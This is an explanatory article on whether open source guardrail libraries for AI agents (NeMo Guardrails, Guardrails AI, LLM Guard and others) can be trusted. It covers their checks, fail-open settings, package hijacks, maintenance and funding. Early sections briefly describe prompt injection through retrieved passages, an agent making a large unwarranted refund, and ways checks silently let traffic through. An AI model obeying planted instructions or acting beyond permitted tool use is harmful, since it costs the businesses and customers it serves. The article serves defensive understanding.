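# Can open source guardrail libraries for AI agents be trusted? Maintenance, funding, supply chain attacks and liability

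## What guardrail libraries do and who maintains them

A guardrail library is a software package that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against rules, and blocks or alters whatever fails. Developers use these libraries with chatbots and with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out with tools such as database search, email or payments. The best-known guardrail libraries are open source, so anyone can read, copy and run the code for free. They depend on other open source packages, which have dependencies of their own. A company that installs a guardrail library therefore leaves part of its safety checking to code written by people it does not pay. How far it can rely on that code depends on what the library can do inside an application and who maintains it.

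### One request, several checks

A shop might use an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, includes a card number and asks for a refund. If the shop uses NeMo Guardrails, a library from the chip maker NVIDIA, the message passes from the shop's code through the library before it can reach the model. The library has five places where a developer can attach a check, or "rail".

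Input rails act on the customer's message. They can reject it, which ends the processing, or alter it, such as by masking the card number before the model receives the text. Dialog rails determine whether the model writes a reply, an action runs, or the customer gets a fixed answer. If the agent looks up the refund policy or the customer's old emails, retrieval rails check each passage and can drop it. Somebody may have planted an instruction in a passage, an attack usually called prompt injection, and a model has no sure way to tell instructions from information.

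Execution rails apply to the model's use of tools. If the model responds to the broken kettle by calling the payment tool with a refund of £900, the rail can examine that call before the tool runs and the tool's result afterwards. Output rails then examine the reply before it reaches the customer, and can block it or remove personal data.

For an agent, the check on tool calls probably matters most, because a payment is hard to get back, while a rude reply is embarrassing. It can also be one of the simplest checks. LiteLLM, an open source gateway that programs use to call many AI models, includes a tool-permission check that, according to the project, works from allow and deny rules. The shop could allow order lookups and deny bank transfers, regardless of what the model outputs.

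Checks on text are less clear-cut. The startup Guardrails AI wrote a library of the same name, whose checks are called validators. The library's page on the Python package registry (PyPI), *guardrails-ai*, gives several examples. One validator compares a phone number with a fixed pattern. Another flags competitors' names: with Apple on the list, it passes the proverb about an apple a day and fails a sentence about a new iPhone. A third scores each sentence for toxic language against a threshold of 0.5. Other validators listed on PyPI send the prompt to a second language model, which scores it for injection attempts. A fixed pattern gives the same result every time, but a classifier or a second model will be wrong at some rate, which the developer has to find out. NVIDIA cautions that its built-in rails "may or may not be suitable for a given production use case" and calls the evaluation of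 such systems an open research question.

Installing the library does not switch on its checks. A NeMo configuration without any rails just forwards requests to the model. Since version 0.24.0, NeMo's checks can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. In the Guardrails AI examples, a failed check raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it.

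### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a check returns no verdict because its server crashes, takes too long, or rejects an expired key. A system that fails closed then blocks the request, so the agent stops working and the shop's customers wait. A system that fails open lets everything through, so the agent keeps working, and can still issue refunds, with nothing checking it.

Developers can often choose whether requests go through when a guardrail is unavailable. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, a guide to connecting one outside checker to the gateway, describes a default of failing closed, which means that if the gateway cannot reach the checker, it blocks the request and the user gets an error. Developers can reverse this with one line of configuration. LiteLLM's documentation for another checker, PromptGuard, explains that failing open lets the request pass unchanged and logs a warning.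 LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* covers a service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. By default, the gateway waits up to ten seconds for the service to answer and blocks the request if the service is down, unless the developer has chosen "allow".

Developers can easily misconfigure whether a guardrail blocks requests or lets them through when it fails. The checker from Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. If the gateway cannot reach the checker, the default is to block the request. If the checker responds but one of its internal checks times out, the default is to let the request through. Fiddler also warns that versions of LiteLLM older than 1.91.0 accept its settings without an error but ignore some of them. A developer could therefore write "closed" in the configuration file and still have a system that lets requests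 through when a check fails.

Both settings apply only when a check returns no answer, so neither protects against a wrong answer. If a mistake or tampering makes a library return "allow" for every request, the software that calls it will treat it as working normally.

### What the library can reach

Guardrails AI's guards normally run inside the application. An imported Python package can read the same memory, files and environment variables as the program that imports it, and developers commonly keep the keys to databases, cloud accounts and AI models in those variables. According to *PyPI*, a vulnerability listing from the security firm Safety, malicious code in the package runs with the privileges of whatever process installs or imports it.

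After Guardrails AI was hijacked in May 2026, the guidance in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, was for affected users to replace any credentials accessible from their machine, including GitHub tokens, cloud provider keys and the tokens developers use to publish packages. These credentials are unrelated to checking text for rude words or card numbers, but they were at risk because the library ran on the same machine.

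By default, NeMo Guardrails sends NVIDIA anonymous usage reports, with details such as the library version and the number of rails of each type. Users can turn this off. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice that the reports contain no prompts, model replies, API keys, file paths or usernames, and anyone can check this by reading the code. But a guardrail library could collect all of these if its authors, or someone posing as them, wanted it to.

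Developers can run the guardrail separately from the application by using the server mode that both NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI offer. The application sends text to a separate process, which returns a verdict. Malicious code in the checker cannot directly access the application's memory, but it can still read every prompt and reply that passes through, along with any keys the server holds. A gateway concentrates even more in one place. A single LiteLLM installation can handle traffic for many different models, and LiteLLM lists more than fifty guardrails that plug into its product, including Guardrails AI.

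### How the code arrives

The most important people in this arrangement are the maintainers, who have permission to change a project's code and publish new versions. They accept changes into a repository, usually on the hosting site GitHub. A release pipeline, a series of automated steps, builds a new version and uploads it to a package registry, a public store from which programs install packages. Python's registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. The user's installer fetches the package from the registry, along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, and their dependencies.

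Most users never look at the repository. They run the package from the registry, which can differ from the code in the repository. The registry publishes a hash of each file, which users can check to confirm that the file has not changed since it was uploaded. The hash does not show that the right person uploaded the file or that the code is harmless. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, which verifies the identity of a named pipeline at each upload, so maintainers do not have to store a long-lived token that could be stolen. According to its registry entry, version 0.9.1 of Guardrails AI was uploaded without Trusted Publishing.

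Guardrail libraries vary widely in how many packages they depend on, and sources count those dependencies differently. DepScope's *guardrails-ai*, an automated listing from April 2026, shows 55 for Guardrails AI, including LiteLLM and some testing tools that an ordinary installation would leave out. DepScope's *nemoguardrails* shows 42 for version 0.21.0 of NVIDIA's library, but it lists the numerical package numpy four times. PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* shows only eight for Meta's LlamaFirewall, but these include large packages such as torch and transformers, so installing it still brings in a lot of code.

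A company that installs one guardrail library may well depend on the upkeep of a dozen projects, because even a single check can rely on outside software. Guardrails AI used to distribute its checks, called validators, through a private registry. With version 0.11.0, it moved them to PyPI as separate public packages and set 6 August 2026 as the end date for the old registry. PyPI now lists 76 packages under the company's name. Several are wrappers around other people's work. The validator for personal data uses Microsoft's Presidio, the one for profanity uses a library called alt-profanity-check, and one of those for prompt injection uses Rebuff, which its owner has since archived.

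### Three kinds of failure

Guardrail libraries can have serious bugs even when their developers intend no harm. In Guardrails AI versions up to 0.6.7, the command for installing add-on checks ran code that came with the add-on without validating it first. releasealert.dev's *guardrails-ai/guardrails* lists the flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. A corrected version helps only the users who install it, and many are slow to do so. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* shows that version 0.21.0 of NVIDIA's library still accounted for 15.5% of downloads over the most recent quarter, although the project had reached 0.25.0 by then.

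A hijacked package is a genuine, trusted package to which an attacker has added a malicious release. The maintainers' own code may be sound. In this kind of attack, the newest version is dangerous and an older one is safe. After the malicious release of Guardrails AI 0.10.1, NVD advised users to upgrade to 0.10.2 or return to 0.10.0.

An abandoned library can become less safe without anyone releasing a bad version, because flaws found after the maintainers stop work are not fixed. Sometimes the owner archives the repository, which leaves the code readable but closed to further fixes. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben on the blog of the software vendor Grepture, points out that the archived library still installs as before, so a user who does not follow the project's news may notice nothing. Abandonment probably harms guardrails more than most software, because people keep finding new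 wordings that get past a detector, and a detector that nobody updates will catch fewer of them each year. A company can also drop one part of a product and keep the rest. Guardrails AI announced the closure, again on 6 August 2026, of the servers that ran the models behind some of its validators, and told users to run those models themselves.

Guarding against one of these failures can increase exposure to another. A team that installs every release on the day it appears gets bug fixes early but also risks installing a hijacked version. Staying on an old version avoids new hijacked releases but leaves known bugs unfixed. Neither habit makes a difference when a project has no new releases.

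### Who maintains the best-known tools

The best-known guardrail libraries belong to companies, either very large ones or startups with investors. Unpaid volunteers, who are often assumed to maintain the open source security software that large companies use for free, are more likely to work on smaller projects, on forks (copies that other people develop separately) and on the libraries' dependencies.

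Ownership is fairly easy to establish, but team size is harder because it can refer to either contributors or maintainers. A contributor is anyone whose change the project has accepted, even a single spelling correction. beam's *Is NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from an automated tracker, counts 116 contributors to NeMo Guardrails. The security company Snyk counts 100 contributors but only four maintainers on the package registry, and DepScope counts one maintainer. The maintainer counts are more relevant to who could publish a bad version. For Guardrails AI, PyPI shows a single personal account on twelve packages, including the main library.

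The trackers also make mistakes. Snyk's *guardrails-ai* lists no contributors for Guardrails AI, while beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) lists 79. Their ratings of a project's health deserve even less weight than their counts. beam labelled Guardrails AI "stalling" with an activity score of 0.6 out of 10, yet beam's *protectai/llm-guard* labels LLM Guard "stable" with a lower score of 0.13. The label reflects change over the past seven days, so a project with almost no activity can be labelled "stable".

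LLM Guard and Rebuff both come from Protect AI, a security startup that Palo Alto Networks has since bought. Most of the tools have a permissive licence, either Apache 2.0 or MIT. The MIT licence, which pepy.tech's *llm-guard* reproduces in full, provides the software "as is" and without warranty. The last row of the table shows a smaller project for comparison, a set of guardrails for the agent framework Pydantic AI. pepy.tech's *pydantic-ai-shields* credits it only to its "Contributors".

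| Tool | Owner or author | Contributors | Licence | Last release | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | 116 (May 2026) | Apache 2.0 | 0.25.0, 19 November 2026 | beam, pepy.tech |
| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI, a startup; part of Harvey since September 2026 | 79 (October 2026) | Apache 2.0 | 0.11.0, mid-2026 | beam, Snyk, Guardrails AI |
| LLM Guard (archived) | Protect AI, now Palo Alto Networks | 24 | MIT | 0.3.16, 19 May 2025 | beam, pepy.tech |
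| Rebuff (archived) | Protect AI, now Palo Alto Networks | – | – | – | PyPI |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | – | – | 1.0.3, 29 May 2025 | PyPI |
| pydantic-ai-shields | "Pydantic AI Shields Contributors" | – | MIT | 0.3.4, 1 June 2026 | pepy.tech |

Ownership of these libraries has changed quickly. Besides Protect AI, the startup Invariant Labs, which built another tool named Guardrails, was sold to Snyk in June 2025 (Tech.eu, *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs*, 2025). Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, bought Guardrails AI on 9 September 2026. Harvey (2026) announced that the two founders and their team would join its product and engineering organisation and start work immediately on Harvey's own AI projects. Harvey praised the open source library, which has more than 250,000 downloads a month, but the announcement contains no commitment to maintain it. Harvey is unlikely to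 lack the money to do so. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* covered both the purchase and the fundraising. As of October, the last change to the library recorded by the tracker was from two weeks before the sale.

A company's name on a library does not guarantee that anyone there is still working on it. Meta published thirteen versions of LlamaFirewall between 23 April and 29 May 2025, several of them placeholders marked "Coming soon". A year later, piwheels' *llamafirewall*, a mirror of Python packages, still showed the last of these as the newest. This may be because LlamaFirewall has few users, with about 6,000 downloads a month. LLM Guard had gone more than a year without a release when its owner archived it, but low use does not explain this, since pepy.tech shows 269,747 downloads in thirty days. NVIDIA's is the only company library in the table with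 a release in the last months of 2026.

There is less evidence about volunteers. Aigis, a smaller guardrail project, is hosted under a personal GitHub account. Its entry on bestpractices.dev, a site where projects answer questions about their own working methods, lists three small tasks for newcomers to start with. Other people have taken up LLM Guard as a fork and promise to patch security problems promptly, according to the fork's PyPI entry, but the promise doesn't show that they do. No company is named for pydantic-ai-shields, though one may still be involved. The package was downloaded 246,634 times in thirty days, close to LLM Guard's total. All these download figures include automated builds, which may install the same package many times a day, so they overstate the number of users.

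The packages that guardrail libraries depend on have different kinds of owners. LiteLLM comes from a company, BerriAI, and Presidio from Microsoft. DepScope also lists guardrails-jsonformer under Guardrails AI. PyPI describes this package as the company's fork of a project by "1rgs", an individual's account name. The startup took over maintaining the fork, so the fork's future now depends on what Harvey decides to do with the rest of Guardrails AI.

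## Four views on whether to trust them

Developers now have the same arguments about guardrail libraries that they have long had about relying on other people's free code. Some trust open code because anyone can read, test and copy it. Others blame most failures on unpaid or underpaid maintenance and want the companies that profit to pay. Some maintainers reply that they never agreed to supply anyone, which leaves users to check the code themselves. Vendors and some supporters of regulation say somebody must be answerable for a safety layer, by contract or by law.

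### Open code earns trust

The programmer Eric Raymond argued for openness in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), writing that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the operating system Linux and developed it over the internet with several thousand part-time programmers.

Raymond argues that people run a program in different ways and bring different skills, so each additional user raises the chance that a particular bug will be obvious to somebody. Bug hunters also need little coordination, because they have to talk to whoever runs the project but not to each other. And people who take the trouble to understand a program and write a fix tend to be worth listening to. Raymond tried the method on his own email program, fetchmail, and considered it a success. He also argued that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed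 under hidden bugs, because so many people were changing it. But both projects attracted willing helpers, so they are weak evidence about open projects whose code few people read.

The longer version of Linus's law requires "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", meaning people who try early versions and help write the code. Download figures can't show whether a guardrail library meets that condition, because they don't count the people who read the code.

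Most of Raymond's practical advice was for maintainers. He told them to release new versions early and often, treat users as fellow developers, and hand a project to a competent successor if they lose interest in it. He had taken over fetchmail's predecessor this way. He also approved of how Linux let users choose between a stable version and a newer, riskier one.

People who defend this view today must account for AI models that quickly find flaws in source code. In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code for that reason, and its chief executive declared that "open source is dead", FOSS Force reported. Discourse (2026), a company that makes open source forum software and sells hosting for it, disagreed. It argued that an attacker's AI can probe a running product without the source, so closing the code mainly shuts out defenders, which it called "a reduction in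 defensive capacity". One of its monthly releases fixed 50 security issues that AI scans had found. But its own team ran those scans and could have run them on closed code too. Discourse also grants that "transparency does not eliminate risk".

Supporters make the same argument for agent guardrails. More than 40 technology companies, led by NVIDIA, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open source earned its role "not by being free, but by being observable", and that the guardrails and enforcement points around an agent should be just as open to testing and audit. The members also have money at stake, because the founding companies oppose restrictions on open AI models and NVIDIA sells the chips those models run on.

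Sahana Chennabasappa, a security engineer at Meta, made a similar case for her company's LlamaFirewall. She told Help Net Security that proprietary safety systems are not transparent or auditable enough for complex AI applications. But in the long gap after LlamaFirewall's last release, users could inspect the code but had no improvements to install.

Supporters of openness have had to admit that public code can contain a serious bug. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the security expert Dan Geer wrote that nobody would have known about the flaw if the code had been closed, but that openness was "no talisman against error" (Schneier on Security, *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*, 2014).

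AI has given open source more reviewers than Raymond could have hoped for, and they have created a problem he did not expect. Torvalds had told him that finding a bug was a bigger challenge than understanding and fixing it, but by 2026 finding bugs had become easy. Poireault (2026) reported in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the OpenSSL team's security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. In May, Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Raymond had thought duplicated effort was almost never a problem for Linux. Maintainers can't simply discard the reports, because many of the newer ones are correct.

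Somebody has to sort the findings and write the fixes. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Both companies sell AI coding tools, but the numbers give some idea of how much skilled work it takes to turn findings into a safer library.

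### Those who profit should pay

In his Coding Horror post *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Discourse, accepts Linus's Law "insofar as it goes", but his title replaces the law's "eyeballs" with "money". People who share his concern argue that reviewing someone else's code is slow and dull, that volunteers have little time for it, and that each company using the code can leave the others to pay for the review.

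Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, made this case after Heartbleed. He was not surprised that a few overworked volunteers had missed the bug, and wrote that the mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often", according to a news report reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange. He told LinuxInsider that more people would help with "the tedious and unsung toil of code review", and that the project could not afford formal audits. Marquess was speaking for an organisation that needed the money. He also conceded, in a text carried by Zeus News, that the developers worked out of "pride in craftsmanship" and a sense of responsibility, not for pay. They already had the motivation, and more money would probably have given them more time.

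Filippo Valsorda (2021), a cryptographer who maintains parts of the programming language Go, wanted maintenance to become "a real, properly paid profession" (*Professional maintainers*). In *How to pay professional maintainers*, he advised companies to pay real money, and to pay it to the maintainers themselves rather than to people outside the project. After leaving Google, he tried this himself by offering companies ongoing contracts that combined maintenance, access to him and some marketing (*The Reciprocal Value of Access to Maintainers*). In *I’m Now a Full-Time Professional Open Source Maintainer*, he reported six clients and an income equal to his total pay at Google. So the model can work, at least for a well-known specialist in code that large companies use, but this doesn't show whether paying maintainers makes the code safer.

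The foundations that look after open source projects and package registries want money for shared infrastructure as well. Eight organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They complained that a few organisations bear most of the cost of the registries, while most large commercial users contribute nothing. They proposed partnerships in which companies pay in proportion to their use, and paid tiers for heavy users, while keeping access open to individuals. In the meantime, companies could download less wastefully, sponsor foundations or employ maintainers.

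The signatories would receive much of this money. One of them, Sonatype, runs Java's main registry and sells software for managing open source risk. The signatories admit that earlier efforts have disappointed, and that "most maintainers of critical projects still receive little or no sustained support".

Open source as a whole isn't short of money, but the money is very unevenly spread. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises an article by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer work and sponsorship, about $2.4 million. The article also cites an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Most users still pay nothing, and some insiders doubt that AI-driven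 attacks will change this. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, who worries that people "will just not care enough to actually do anything about it".

This view applies more to the dependencies of guardrail libraries than to the libraries themselves. NVIDIA and Harvey can afford to maintain their own libraries, but a user who paid either company couldn't be sure that any of the money would reach the people who write the smaller packages those libraries depend on.

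### Users must check what they take

Thomas Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, rejects the idea that volunteers belong to anyone's "software supply chain". A car maker has a business relationship with the firms that make its seats and cables, and can negotiate how they work. A company that downloads a free library has no such relationship with its author, so Depierre sees no basis for rules about how he should test code, publish versions or protect his accounts. He translates the "as is" clause in open source licences as "If you use this, I owe you nothing", which means a company that builds its product on his code does so at its own risk. He would gladly become a supplier for a fair price and under a different licence.

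Depierre (2024) argues in *You Are All On The Hobbyists Maintainers' Turf Now* that a security scheme will fail if it needs more time than volunteer maintainers have, because they will ignore it. He cites a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, in which 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. He combines this with another company's estimate that 77% of the code in commercial software is open source, and concludes that hobbyists maintain about 46% of all code in use, though he warns in a footnote that the two figures can't properly be combined. He guesses that a typical weekend maintainer has one or two hours a month for a project, so "anything you offer must fit in 1h per month".

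Depierre doubts that money would change much. In *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* (2026), he imagines an engineer in North America or Western Europe who supports a family on $5,000 a month after tax. Few projects attract that much in donations, and most hobby packages don't need forty hours a week. Part-time jobs hardly exist in software. Grants often last six to twelve months, and finding the next job can take just as long, so a maintainer who accepted a grant would soon be job-hunting instead of fixing bugs. Depierre thinks it would take something like three years of Silicon Valley pay with no demands attached. His model is rough and based on his own experience, and Valsorda is a counterexample, but it explains why Valsorda's success may be hard to repeat across thousands of small packages.

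Depierre writes that maintainers know how fragile the present arrangement is and are "terrified" of causing a disaster. They want help, but only if it saves them work. Companies and hobbyists still understand each other poorly, a problem he discussed at length on the podcast Open Source Security (2025).

David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation has proposed, as a compromise, calling open source projects "sources" instead of "suppliers". He points out that a lake can be a water source, but nobody would call it a water supplier. The comparison fits Depierre's argument because people who draw water from a lake have to test and filter it themselves.

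In practice, users would have to find out what software they run, check it before installing it, and limit what it can reach. Many can't yet do the first. The authors Zorz summarises think that finding out how their software is governed and maintained, and how secure it is, is perhaps the largest challenge for most institutions. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an application's components, would help, but most open source applications don't come with one. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether anyone still maintains each component.

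Depierre's argument fits companies less well than volunteers. NVIDIA, Meta and Harvey can pay staff to maintain their libraries. Their licences disclaim responsibility just as a hobbyist's does, but a company that gives away a library to attract customers benefits from its users, which weakens the moral claim that it owes them nothing.

### Someone must be answerable

People who want someone answerable for a guardrail argue that its constant upkeep can't depend on goodwill. Ben, writing for Grepture after LLM Guard's closure, says that "an archived security library is a liability." He recommends moving the checks out of the application and into a gateway run by a company, which maintains the detection models and handles upgrades. Grepture sells such a gateway. Ben also argues that a library checks only the requests developers remember to send through it, while a gateway checks all the traffic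 that passes through it. He concedes that gateways usually don't check for bias or validate the model's output, and suggests keeping a small check inside the application for those.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are selling a similar promise for open source in general. In May, IBM (2026) announced Project Lightwell and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. Paying subscribers receive tested security patches for open source packages, including AI frameworks. Early participants included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa. Red Hat says the catalogue held more than 6,500 repaired, digitally signed and certified packages by the commercial launch. It also adds fixes to the older versions that customers already run. If this works as advertised, customers would no longer have to choose between keeping known bugs and installing a new release. So far, the evidence for it comes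 from the sellers and their partners.

Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, explained to Poireault why customers might want such a service. Banks had told the company that AI models were finding flaws in their software that they were "not equipped to fix". Chainguard sells secured versions of open source software, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. But if large banks struggle to fix these flaws, a team of two developers is unlikely to do better on its own.

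Futurum Group's *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B* sets out the main risk of this approach. Open source could split into a trusted tier for paying customers and an unsupported one for everyone else, with a single company deciding what counts as trusted. Red Hat responds that it submits its fixes to the original projects so that everyone can benefit. But the maintainers would still have to review and accept those fixes, and many already have more reports than they can handle.

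A foundation could take on the role instead of a vendor. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a scheme to speed up the repair of open source flaws, and its financial sector forum set up another that month. A foundation doesn't depend on one product's sales and is less likely than a startup to be bought and redirected, but it relies on its members for funding.

Others would rather create the duty by law. Pelican Crossing (2014), a blog, supported a proposal to make vendors certify that their products are secure by default. The blog noted that this would cover even obscure open source libraries, because ordinary users only use them as part of a vendor's product. The volunteers who write these libraries would have no new duties.

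In these arguments, "answerable" can mean either repairing the software or paying for the harm it caused. Grepture and Lightwell offer repairs. A customer who also wants compensation needs a contract or a law that provides for it.

### Where the views combine

Few people hold only one of these views. Valsorda's contracts keep the code open, pay the person who maintains it and give the client somebody to call. Depierre would accept much the same deal, and disagrees mainly about how many maintainers could make a living from it. His refusal to act as a supplier is also compatible with the proposal in Pelican Crossing, since both put the burden on the company that sells the finished product. Vendors can also open their code, as Grepture does with the core of its gateway, which customers can run on their own servers.

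The online shop from earlier could combine all four views. It might choose an open guardrail library, pay a maintainer or vendor to maintain it, store the payment keys where the library can't access them, and specify in a written contract who must respond when something breaks.

Other combinations don't work. If Depierre is right about how volunteers would respond, a company can't demand that they follow its security procedures without paying them. Lightwell's premium service lets financial firms report flaws and request fixes under an embargo, a period of secrecy before publication. Open projects use embargoes too, but during that period the wider public can't do the checking that Raymond's argument relies on.

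### Six disputed questions

Most of these authors were not writing about guardrail libraries, so the predictions in the table below are largely inferred from their reasoning. On some questions, supporters of all four views would expect the same outcome for different reasons. For example, they would probably all agree that a small team is easier to take over, so the more useful evidence is who notices the tampering first. It would support openness if an outsider spotted it in the public code, or having a vendor if a paid monitoring service did.

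A library's failure at a rich company counts against the case for funding only if the company was paying to maintain that library.

| Question | Open code earns trust | Those who profit should pay | Users must check | Someone must be answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does paying maintainers make shared software safer? | Only if more people then read and test the code | Yes: paid maintainers have time to review code and fix flaws | Seldom for hobby projects, where the money is too little or too brief | Yes, if a contract specifies the work; donations do less |
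| Are small teams easier to take over? | Yes, but outsiders should spot the tampering | Yes, because tired volunteers welcome any offer of help | Yes, and users should plan for it | Yes, unless an organisation controls who can publish |
| Does company backing protect a package? | Not much, unless outsiders can still inspect it | Yes, while the company pays for upkeep | Not reliably, because the licence still promises nothing | Yes for paying customers, less so for users of a free version |
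| What happens when a guardrail library is abandoned? | Someone competent takes it over or forks it | A fork without funding fades as well | Users have to notice and move | Customers with a contract get support; others get none |
| What can audits, scans and certificates find? | A great deal, if many people can check the code and the results | Many flaws, but unpaid maintainers can't fix them all | Enough to help users who run the checks themselves | Enough to rely on, if the certifier accepts responsibility |
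| How far can users protect themselves? | Quite far, since they can read, test and fork the code | Only partly, because precautions don't repair the library | Far enough to contain most failures | Large firms can do a lot; small ones need a vendor |

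## Does paying maintainers make shared software safer?

People who want companies to pay for open source often cite Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in April 2014. OpenSSL had very little money before the disclosure and much more afterwards, and the project improved. But the whole industry started watching OpenSSL at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the money.

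### Heartbleed and OpenSSL's budget

OpenSSL encrypts the traffic between many websites and their visitors. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature, the heartbeat, which tests whether a connection is still open. The code did not check the length of a message, so a computer at one end of a connection could read up to 64 kilobytes of memory from the computer at the other, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014). That memory might contain passwords, card details or the private key with which a website proves its identity. Google found the flaw two years later, and the security firm Codenomicon found it soon afterwards. OpenSSL's developers fixed it quickly, but every affected website still had to install the new version.

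Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, described its finances that month in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News reproduced. Donations typically came to about $2,000 a year. An essay in ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines. A press article that Zeus News also carried reported that the largest unconditional gift had been $10,000 and that donations in the week of Heartbleed were $841.70. By the time Marquess wrote his essay, donations had reached about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10.

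OpenSSL earned most of its income from contracts, and its total income never exceeded $1 million a year. The developers charged $250 an hour, but Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Stephen Henson was the only developer with no other regular job. Marquess had been stunned to learn that his own consulting income was more than five times Henson's income.

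OpenSSL had more paid work than it could do, but very few of the contracts covered code review or routine maintenance. Customers wanted particular features, or help with a US government certification that Marquess thought didn't improve the overall quality of the code. He wanted at least six full-time developers who wouldn't have to look for contract work. A company that pays a guardrail library's maintainer to add a feature could likewise leave the maintainer less time to look for flaws in the existing code.

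More reviewers might still have missed the bug. The programmer who introduced it had a good record and had helped write the standard for the heartbeat feature, and other team members had reviewed the code. Security researchers had studied OpenSSL for years without noticing the bug. But Google and Codenomicon, which could both pay people to look for flaws, did find it.

### What the money changed

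Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund neglected open source projects. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies each promised $300,000 over three years. The foundation had raised $5.4 million within two months, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026). If all the pledges ran for three years, OpenSSL and the other projects had about $1.8 million a year to share.

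The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. The project also changed how it worked. In a roadmap published in June 2014, the team admitted to a backlog of bug reports, poor documentation, too little code review and no clear plan for releases. By the end of the year it had a written security policy and a release strategy that set out for users how long each version would receive fixes. Developers also began to require that a second team member review each change before it was accepted.

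The money clearly paid for the two full-time posts. It's less clear that it led to the new rules, which cost nothing to write. But following them takes time, and a team with one full-time developer would have struggled to review every change twice.

Publicity also prompted work on the code. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD started a fork called LibreSSL within days and deleted tens of thousands of lines of old code, without waiting for the initiative. Google started another fork, BoringSSL. Some of the improvement at OpenSSL would probably have happened without any grants.

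The compression tool xz is a rough comparison for OpenSSL. It became just as notorious in 2024, when someone who had gained its maintainer's trust planted a backdoor. Linux Stans reports no new funding after that, and the maintainer, Lasse Collin, made 97% of the changes in 2025, so publicity alone did not bring xz a second regular developer. These are only two cases, and a compression tool needs less work than an encryption library, but they suggest that money made a real difference to staffing at OpenSSL.

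It is harder to measure whether OpenSSL now has fewer flaws, because a better-staffed project also finds and reports more of them. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws that the security startup AISLE had found with AI, some of them more than twenty years old. They had remained through more than a decade of paid development and another audit, which Alpha-Omega (2024), a fund for open source security, paid for in 2023. Paying maintainers had not eliminated the old bugs, but it meant that people were available to fix them.

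There is little evidence from other projects, and much of it comes from companies that sell maintenance. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift pays maintainers to follow such practices, and well-organised projects may attract money more easily.

Some projects struggled despite having sponsors. External Secrets Operator, a tool for handling passwords and keys, stopped releasing updates in 2025 after four maintainers burned out and only one active contributor remained. SoftwareSeni's *why the open source maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency* quotes the project's explanation that "money doesn’t write code, review pull requests, or manage releases". The sponsors' money would have helped more if it had paid someone to work on the project full time before the others left.

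### Who pays in 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation, replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020. Alpha-Omega, a fund that works alongside OpenSSF, makes many of the grants. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, and Amazon Web Services has since joined them. Alpha-Omega lists early grants of $400,000 to the Eclipse Foundation and $275,000 to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. In 2023 it made ten grants to eight organisations.

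Alpha-Omega's grant total for 2024 is uncertain. It reported nearly $6 million on the OpenSSF's website but nearly $4.5 million in the same text on its own site. According to both versions, the money helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and RubyGems, and paid for work on the Linux kernel.

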